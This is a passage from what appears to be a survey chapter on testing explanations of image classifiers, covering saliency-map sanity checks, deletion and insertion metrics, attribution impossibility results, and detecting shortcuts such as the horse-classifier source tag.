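To test their pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues placed a flower over ImageNet photographs. They used a vision-language model to pick out the heads whose pictures clearly showed a flower, then removed those heads' contributions one after another. The encoder's output moved back towards its output for the original photograph. It moved further than when they removed the same number of other heads at random, and almost as far as when they chose heads directly by their effect. A flower in a head's picture was therefore a useful guide to what that head contributed.

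In another test, removing heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to change the output more, but some of those heads had little effect, possibly because later components compensate when a head is missing. The factor of 100 pushes activations far outside their normal range, which may change what they represent, and the diffusion model can add artefacts to the pictures.

### What a realistic image can hide

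A realistic generator can mislead even if it works perfectly, as the formula for q shows. Suppose a unit responds to black and white stripes, with an activation of 5 whether they are on a zebra or fill the whole image. The formula multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of image by exp(5β), so if zebras are 1,000 times as common as stripes alone in natural photographs, they remain 1,000 times as common in the generated pictures at every β. Nearly all the pictures will show zebras, although the unit doesn't respond to the animal's shape. Even if stripes alone gave an activation of 6, zebras would still be about 50 times as common at β = 3.

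A high activation does not prove that the most noticeable object in a picture caused it. Zhou and colleagues showed this by also guiding the images towards a text description of a great white shark. The images changed greatly to match the description, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

They defend natural images as the reference because people can interpret them and the model learned from them. They acknowledge that this choice can miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. The zebra images are useful for showing which ordinary photographs activate the unit, but they are a poor guide to how it will respond to other striped objects, such as a sofa.

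Methods with weaker priors, such as MACO, are more likely to show the stripes alone, but their pictures are harder to read and may contain artefacts. DiffExplainer's "a texture of" prompt is another way to look for the stripes, if the generator can draw them. Both can suggest that the stripes matter more than the animal, which can then be tested by editing images. If the unit detects stripes, removing them from the zebra should lower its activation, and adding them to the sofa should raise it.

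## Tests of whether a visualisation depends on the model

Like generated pictures, attribution maps can mislead, because a sharp outline of a husky looks like an explanation even if the classifier had little influence on the outline. Researchers have therefore developed tests that do not depend on how convincing a picture looks. The simplest is to damage the classifier and check whether the map changes.

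### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a map explains what a classifier has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and moving towards the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages, and they compared the map with the original after each one. In the second test, they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

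The second test used networks trained on small pictures of digits and clothes whose labels had been shuffled, so that a shirt might be labelled "boot". Each network was trained until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, which fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still marked most of the digit.

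Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network, the shape of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values of the attributions kept much of their original ranking. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost at once. Suppose three pixels have attributions of 3, −2 and 1 before scrambling and −3, 2 and 1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values and −1 for the signed values, so whether the method passes depends on the similarity measure.

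The bird remains visible because both methods multiply a quantity by the pixel values. If we multiply the same photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results look alike, since dark pixels stay near zero in both.

### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier and usually no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some attribution maps. The gradient of a single convolutional layer can produce the same effect.

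A network's gradient can mark the edges in an image without any training. For example, in a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1 and 0. If these values pass through ReLUs and the score is the sum of the outputs, only the middle ReLU is on, so the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0), which is nonzero only at the edge. With other filters, the gradient may be nonzero in an area of uniform brightness, but it is constant there because the nearby ReLUs are all in the same state. At an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the gradient changes.

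A map can therefore show the outline of a husky because the photograph contains one. A viewer who recognises the husky may then assume that the classifier recognised it too.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Similar maps from a trained and a random network are not always evidence against a method. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and built tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different parts of the image.

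In one task, the network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some of the pictures contained an added rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In a third, each input combined two small ImageNet pictures, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group.

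Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all three tasks. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both. Plain gradients did the same in the tasks with two objects. Yona and Greenfeld judged only example maps, by eye, and the network trained on pairs was right only about 77% of the time. The examples still show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. This is consistent with its failure on ordinary photographs, where a reconstruction of the main object can look like a good explanation for almost any network.

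The order of scrambling can also affect the result. Starting at the top leaves the early layers intact until last, and these layers respond to edges and textures, so they can preserve an outline in the map. But order does not explain why guided backpropagation failed the test, because its maps also stayed almost the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled one layer at a time.

Noise can make a method seem more sensitive to the weights than it is, because two noisy maps have little in common whatever produced them. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares methods on satellite images, cites evidence that random maps can score highly when the test scrambles the weights from the top layer down.

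A designer can also build a method to pass these tests. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive or the lowest negative value there. A pixel that gets 2 for "wolf" and 3 for "husky" is removed from the "wolf" map. In a random network with 1,000 classes, the chosen class has the highest or lowest value at only a pixel or two in every thousand, so the map goes almost blank and the method passes. Removing pixels that support another class more strongly is reasonable, but the map goes almost blank because there are many classes, which does not show that the trained network's map is right.

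If a method fails such a test, that is a good reason not to use it to look for faults in networks like the one tested, on similar images, because its map could look the same for a sound classifier and a faulty one. Passing shows only that the map changes when the weights change, which would also be true of a method that generated new random noise for each network.

### Deletion and insertion curves

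Removal tests ask more of a map, namely that its highest-ranked pixels should matter most to the score. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the deletion test, which removes regions in order of importance, and the insertion test, which adds them in the same order to an empty or blurred image. Both run the classifier after each step, and the result is the average height of the curve:

average score = (1/(n + 1)) × sum over k = 0 … n of f(image after k steps)

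where n is the number of regions. A low average is better for deletion and a high one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph has four regions: ground, trees, coat and sky. The "wolf" score gets 2 points if the ground or the trees are white, and 1 point for the texture of the coat. The sky has no effect. Map A ranks the regions in the order ground, trees, coat, sky, and map B ranks them in the order ground, coat, trees, sky. Blurring removes the texture of the coat but leaves the snow white.

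| Test | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black filling | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 (average 1.4) | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 (average 1.6) | A |
| Deletion, blurred filling | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 (average 2.6) | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 (average 2.4) | B |
| Insertion into a black image | 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 (average 2.0) | 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 (average 2.2) | B |

With the same classifier and the same two maps, changing the filling reverses the ranking, and so does changing from deletion to insertion. Map A does better under deletion because both snowy regions are removed early, and either one alone is enough for the 2 points. Map B does better under insertion because the second snowy region is left until later, and it adds nothing once the first is visible.

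*Back to the Baseline* compared over 15 attribution methods on a real network, a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 images, and found that their ranking in the deletion test also depended heavily on the filling. It proves that for linear models, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible methods if the filling is zero, whereas the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds uniform noise. This is because setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the score, while adding noise changes the score in proportion to the weight alone.

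Insertion rankings were more stable across fillings because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike a photograph. This is worrying because the test may then reward maps that quickly make the image look normal to the network.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a poor filling for removed patches can hide nearly all differences between methods. They tested a vision transformer that classified breast scans, using a black filling that was darker than anything in the scans. The last column shows the results when they instead blocked the transformer's attention to the removed patches. Lower scores are better.

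| Order of removal | Black filling | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random removal order with the black filling, but all three methods clearly beat the random order when attention was blocked. Every removal test should therefore include a random order for comparison. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers, ranked above Grad-CAM under some fillings and below it under others, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The scan classifier was only 57% accurate, so the exact scores may not carry over to better networks.

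### Retraining after removal

When removing pixels lowers a classifier's score, the cause may be lost evidence or the unfamiliar appearance of the altered image. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these explanations. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, their unfamiliarity should no longer affect the result. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did little better in this test than a random ranking.

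But the new network can learn to use evidence that the original network ignored. Suppose a map correctly marks the snow that the original network relies on to recognise wolves. After ROAR removes the snow, the new network can learn to recognise wolves by their muzzles and be just as accurate. The map then scores badly even though it was right about the original network. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels contain information about the class that is hard to replace, not whether the original network used them.

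A fixed filling can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels form the outline of a wolf, the new network can recognise the wolf from the shape of the hole. ROAD, a later test, is designed to reduce such effects with fillings that look more like ordinary image content.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Deletion uses only the ranking of the pixels. Infidelity also tests the size of the attributions, by treating the map as a prediction of how the score will change. If φᵢ is the attribution of pixel i and a random change subtracts Iᵢ from that pixel, then

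infidelity = average over changes of (sum over i of Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of pixels with a filling and correlates the total attribution of each group with the drop in the score.

Suppose a map predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3 for three changes, and the true drops are 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but infidelity is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.67. Doubling every attribution reduces infidelity to 0 and leaves the correlation unchanged. Scale alone can therefore make the two measures disagree about a map.

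Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested the metrics by damaging explanations by known amounts. Infidelity did not detect a shuffled explanation, and two measures of how concentrated an explanation is gave better scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones. They used tabular data, so the result may not apply to photographs. But Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, also judged infidelity unreliable for models that read documents. This matters for the soft pullbacks of Satkiewicz and colleagues, whose largest gains were in infidelity, though they also improved on some other measures.

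Faithfulness correlation also has practical problems. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that it barely separated 13 attribution methods. They used 20 random groups of 224 pixels per image, with each group covering less than half a percent of the picture. Hiding so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the classifier's score, and 20 groups give only a rough estimate of the correlation. They limit their conclusion to these settings.

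### Tests with a known answer

Composite images avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides which part determines the label. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, a correct map should mark the espresso and leave out the baboon. A mosaic is similar but needs no retraining. The researcher joins photographs of, say, four classes in a grid, computes the map for one class and measures how much of the attribution falls on the matching photograph. If 70% of the attribution for "wolf" falls on the wolf photograph, the score is 0.7, while a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

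Both tests assume that the network uses the evidence the researcher expects. If the wolf classifier relies on snow and the mosaic also contains a snowy mountain, a faithful map should mark the mountain, but the test would count that as a mistake. A network trained on composites can also misclassify an image, and a faithful map should then show the features that caused the error.

Synthetic datasets with removable parts allow more controlled tests. A program can draw a bird with and without its beak, and the change in the class score measures how much the beak matters to the network. The program also draws the background behind the missing beak, so the gap needs no artificial filling. A map passes if the parts with the most attribution are also those whose removal changes the score most. The test therefore compares the map with the classifier's own behaviour rather than with a box that a person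 drew around the bird.

Nishankar and colleagues show that we learn little from checking whether the brightest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. On Swin, a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest point always fell inside the box, but a random point did so 61% of the time because the objects were large and central. When they used the object's exact outline instead, only 51% of Grad-CAM's attribution on Swin lay inside it, and no method exceeded 60% on any of the eight networks.

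Success on synthetic images is weak evidence that a method will work on natural ones, where cues may overlap or replace one another. In a mosaic, the evidence for each class lies in its own square, whereas the snow in a husky photograph surrounds the dog and may appear in several places. Results can differ even between synthetic tasks, as they did for Integrated Gradients in Katakam's experiments. However, a method that fails on a simple task with a known answer has a definite weakness.

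Even when the correct answer is known, the result depends on how one measures agreement. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared attribution maps with several candidate answers and scored the agreement with soft and hard versions of the same metrics. On two-dimensional synthetic images, the two versions ranked the candidate answers similarly, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.67, so about five in six pairs kept their order. The best-matching answer still changed for one of the four attribution methods, and on three-dimensional synthetic images it changed for two.

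### How far the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric often came last by another, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) later compared 17 attribution methods using 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and complexity. For each method, they tested whether its ranks from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the metrics mostly agreed about three methods, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. For four others, including occlusion and gradient times input, the ranks were significantly closer than random in only about 27% of cases.

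Expected Gradients also performed best overall. Kavak and Wachinger's top-ranked method averages over baselines of random noise. Two separate comparisons therefore favour averaging over many baselines, which is better evidence than ranking first on a single metric.

In a 2026 comparison, Saifullah and colleagues applied 17 metrics to 13 methods on four document models. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics, and occlusion was the most faithful method overall. However, many faithfulness metrics hide parts of the input and measure the change in the output, which is also how occlusion builds its map. Such metrics may agree partly because they share this procedure.

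Results also transfer poorly between classifiers. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the attribution methods on each of eight networks by how well they located the object, and the average rank correlation between networks was only 0.35. Grad-CAM tied for first place on ResNet-50 but came last on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. On that network, the brightest point of its map fell inside the object's bounding box 55% of the time, less often than a random point would. This test measures location rather than faithfulness, but it is a reason not to apply a ranking from one kind of network to another.

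Maps known to be wrong are a useful control. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) used three dummy methods, such as random maps, to expose unreliable rankings in a comparison of 14 metrics. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a plainly wrong map called Fake-CAM outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

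### What "state-of-the-art faithfulness" means

Some methods optimise the score that researchers then use to judge them. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce maps for an unchanged classifier. At each training step, they keep only the k highest-ranked pixels, for a random k, and adjust the second network so that the classifier's output stays close to its output for the full image. Repeating this for many values of k approximately maximises the area under the insertion curve.

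Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if one accepts the curve as a measure of faithfulness. They also note that a single ranking gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains the best set one region smaller. If region c is the best single region but a and b are the best pair, no ranking can be right for both sizes. Their method also does well on other measures and passes the weight-scrambling test, which is better support than the insertion score alone.

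A high score also does not prove that a method's new component produced it. DiffIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, steers its paths with a network trained to predict the insertion and deletion results. Kavak and Wachinger point out that, in the DiffIG paper's experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off. They attribute the gain to averaging over many paths.

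A claim of state-of-the-art faithfulness therefore means that a method had the best results on certain tests, with certain networks, images and fillings. The claim is stronger if the lead holds under several fillings and on metrics that the method did not optimise, and if random maps do clearly worse.

People often want to use tests of a map to draw conclusions about the classifier. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) checked Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight scrambling, and concluded that their network's predictions follow the signing hand. These checks can show that the maps depend on the weights and that the marked regions affect the score, but ruling out that the background also affects it would require changing the background behind the same hand.

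A good score also does not mean that a map is useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric were all poor predictors of how much attribution methods helped people in practice.

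## What a person can infer from a visualisation

People usually look at an attribution map to predict what the classifier would do with a different image, for example whether the "wolf" score would fall if the snow behind the husky were slightly darker. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that for a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients, the attributions alone cannot guarantee a better answer to such questions than guessing, because models with identical attributions can respond to the same change in opposite ways.

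### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which features can be added.
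2. The model may be any member of a rich class. For any behaviour near the image, the class has to include models that behave that way there and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
3. The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. If the method averages over many baselines, at least some of them have to lie outside it. A black image is usually far enough away.
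4. The user has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the image, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with it", and sees only the attributions.

Let p be the user's chance of being right about the least favourable model whose score rises, and q the chance of being right about the least favourable one whose score falls. Under these premises,

p + q ≤ 1

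Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1. No way of reading the attributions can beat both of these strategies in the worst case.

One feature is enough to see why. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

A(x) = x
B(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

Suppose two models, A and B, each compute a score from a single feature. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while B's rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0, which is 1 for both models. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's score to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8. Someone who takes a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the score would therefore be wrong about B.

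Two models can also behave the same way near the input but have different attributions. A model C could start at 3, fall to 0.5 at the midpoint and then follow A exactly. Near the input it behaves like A, but its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2.

The general proof constructs such a model for every attribution and every behaviour near the image. When there are many features, the model's score depends on only one of them, so by linearity the method must give the others zero attribution.

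This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a simple family of curves, *a*xⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope at the input in at least a quarter of cases. Such curves aren't used to classify images, so the experiments with real networks are more informative.

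### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They changed one feature of a test input at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions.

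Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

The image results are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel by 10% hardly affects most classifiers, and a map could be wrong about single pixels but right about the region they belong to. The results are still a good reason not to read a bright pixel as a prediction of what changing that pixel would do.

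### What the theorem leaves standing

The plain gradient does distinguish the two models in the example. At x = 1 it is 1 for A and −2 for B, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, and that complete and linear methods can fail even at this because their values also depend on the distant baseline.

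The gradient does not show how small a change to the image has to be for the prediction to hold. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could behave on a sample of other inputs. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could have the given slope at the image and bend right next to it. Knowing a limit on how fast the gradient can change helps, but knowing a limit on the function's steepness does not.

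Suppose the gradient with respect to a feature is 3 and changes by at most 10 per unit of the feature. Raising the feature by d then raises the score by at least 3d − 5d², which is 0.4 for d = 0.2. Without the limit on how fast the gradient changes, the same increase in the feature could lower the score.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class. A counterfactual is uninformative about continuous functions in general unless it is guaranteed to be the nearest such input, which would establish that no smaller change alters the class. Edits made with a diffusion model come from a search that does not guarantee this. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tables of data and leave the consequences for images to future work.

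One way around the theorem is therefore to restrict the model class. In the extreme case, a linear model, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. Another way is to run the model on the nearby inputs and observe its outputs.

If the output cannot change faster than a known limit, a model that responds to a feature somewhere in a range has to respond over a whole stretch of it. Suppose a random value falls in that stretch with probability r. Then n random queries find the response with probability

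1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 0.4, five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, an output change of more than 1% when the pixel values vary by 5%. This approach is feasible for ten pixels but not for 150,528 pixel values, so one has to choose what to vary. A property such as fur colour is more manageable because it reduces thousands of pixel changes to a single quantity.

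### Changing one property gradually

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, presented in 2026 at the computer-vision conference WACV, make such changes with an image editor. The editor is a diffusion model that follows a written instruction, such as one to darken a dog's fur, and a guidance setting controls how strongly it does so. Raising this setting in equal steps produces a series of images in which the fur gets gradually darker. The method runs the classifier on each image and computes

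score = average over the images of |slope of the classifier's output|

If the probability of "cat" is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 over four images, the slopes estimated from neighbouring images are 0.1, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.3, and the score is their mean, 0.25. Noise in the outputs would also produce slopes, so Penzel and Denzler compare the score with the scores of 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs.

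Gradual changes can reveal effects that a comparison of two images would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person with brown hair. As the hair turns grey, the classifier may predict an older age, but once it is platinum white the prediction may return to "young". A person who saw only the first and last images would infer that hair colour has no effect.

A test of the method used three networks for classifying cats and dogs. The first was trained only on dark cats and light dogs, the second only on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on an unbiased mixture. When the editor darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks changed their prediction, while the unbiased one still predicted "dog". Darkening the background changed no predictions.

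The scores for this photograph distinguished the biased networks from the unbiased one much less clearly than the predictions did. Fur colour scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The score measures how much a property changes the output, not whether the property outweighs everything else. Averages over all test photographs of dark cats separated the networks better, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

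Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with attribution maps as a way to predict whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the two biased networks, the score was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time. Occlusion, the best of the map methods, was right 67.7% and 67.1% of the time. The comparison unfairly favours the score, because the score is computed from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, and those outputs also determine the correct answer. The result is still good evidence for testing a property directly.

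The method depends on several assumptions about the editor, most importantly that it changes only the named property. An editor learns from images in which properties occur together, so an instruction to darken the fur might also change the breed or the lighting. Penzel and Denzler recommend looking at the edited images and show some of their own failed edits. Inspection can catch a changed breed, but it might miss a faint pattern that affects the classifier.

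The score also assumes that equal steps in the guidance setting produce equal changes in the property. If the fur stays light for half the series and then suddenly darkens, the average slope partly reflects the editor's uneven changes. Finally, someone has to name the property first, so the method cannot discover a cue that nobody has thought of.

It also works without an editor. In skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanomas. Four networks trained on data with this bias scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053, while the same designs trained without it scored 0.0006 or less. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable. CLIP matched the animals to their names best when the animals stood side-on, and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera.

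### The horse and the source tag

Explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the class in the available images but have no real connection with it. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal shortcuts, because they work on the test images too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images tend to come from the same source as the training images.

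The best-known success involves a horse classifier described in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The classifier was an older kind of model, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the older model they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

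Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Without these edits, the heatmap would have been much weaker evidence. For *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. They then made heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

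All five attribution methods strongly highlighted the watermark in every setting, even for networks trained on images without one. Whether a photograph contained the watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the attribution that area received, while the training setting explained at most 3%. Yet the networks in the first setting did rely on the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats.

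Clark and colleagues tested methods including Integrated Gradients and the version of relevance propagation used for the horse, but not plain gradients or Grad-CAM. They also discarded the signs of the attributions, which can hide differences between networks. The finding about the horse classifier still holds, because cutting and pasting the tags established it independently of the map. However, their result undermines similar claims that rest only on a highlighted watermark.

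### When nobody knows the shortcut

The person inspecting a classifier usually has no list of its possible faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) simulated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on one of these features only if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that feature. They counted a network as sound only if adding the feature moved fewer than 10%.

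When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the maps marked it whether or not the network relied on it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the plain gradient maps for dog breeds matched the tag's location with a score of 0.71 if the network relied on the tag and 0.76 if it did not. On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

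TCAV tests a concept that the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. It could not detect the blur, and testing other concepts did not reveal the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

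| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network. The explanations made people who had not been told about the shortcuts more doubtful, lowering their median answer from 4 to 3, but that much doubt might not keep a faulty network out of a hospital.

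*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods can reveal an unknown shortcut. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations for models with and without the shortcut. This comparison may be useful if a model without the shortcut is available, but an engineer with a single suspect network rarely has such a model.

In a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every training picture of a car had a white marker of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner, and no picture of a cat did. On new pictures without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the pixel gradient. With only two classes, a missing marker is evidence for "cat", so the network has a reason to respond to an empty corner. Someone who knows nothing about the marker could notice that the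 maps often highlight this corner and investigate. If the network relied on a blurred background instead, the maps would give no such obvious clue.

Looking at many heatmaps together also improves the chances of finding a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of a whole class by similarity and found four strategies for recognising horses, two of which used the tag. Grouping the heatmaps also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. For the "aeroplane" class, the network was using the plain blue padding added at the edges to make the pictures square, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

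*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each photograph into labelled segments and tabulates their attributions over many images. The method found shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group or segment is a fault, and the maps need to be accurate enough to form meaningful groups.

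Even without shortcuts, it is hard to predict how much a map will help. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely across three practical scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that in the husky and wolf scenario, uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than having no explanation.

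### Whether people understand internal features

Feature visualisations and example photographs are meant to help people understand a unit inside the network. In the usual test, a person sees images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated this test by replacing the person with a program that measures how similar images look. The automated ranking of nine models closely matched the human one (rank correlation 0.94). Across more than 70 million units in 835 models, better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units by this automated measure.

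In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The weakly activating examples were apparently enough to rule out some answers.

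This affects comparisons between models. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from these new starting points, ResNet-50 gained 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the order reverses. The automated test uses the same kind of question and may share the bias.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people could not answer by ruling out a wrong image. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and chose those that mattered most to the predictions for 559 images. For each feature, people saw a MACO visualisation and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with RISE heatmaps showing where in the photographs the feature was active. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

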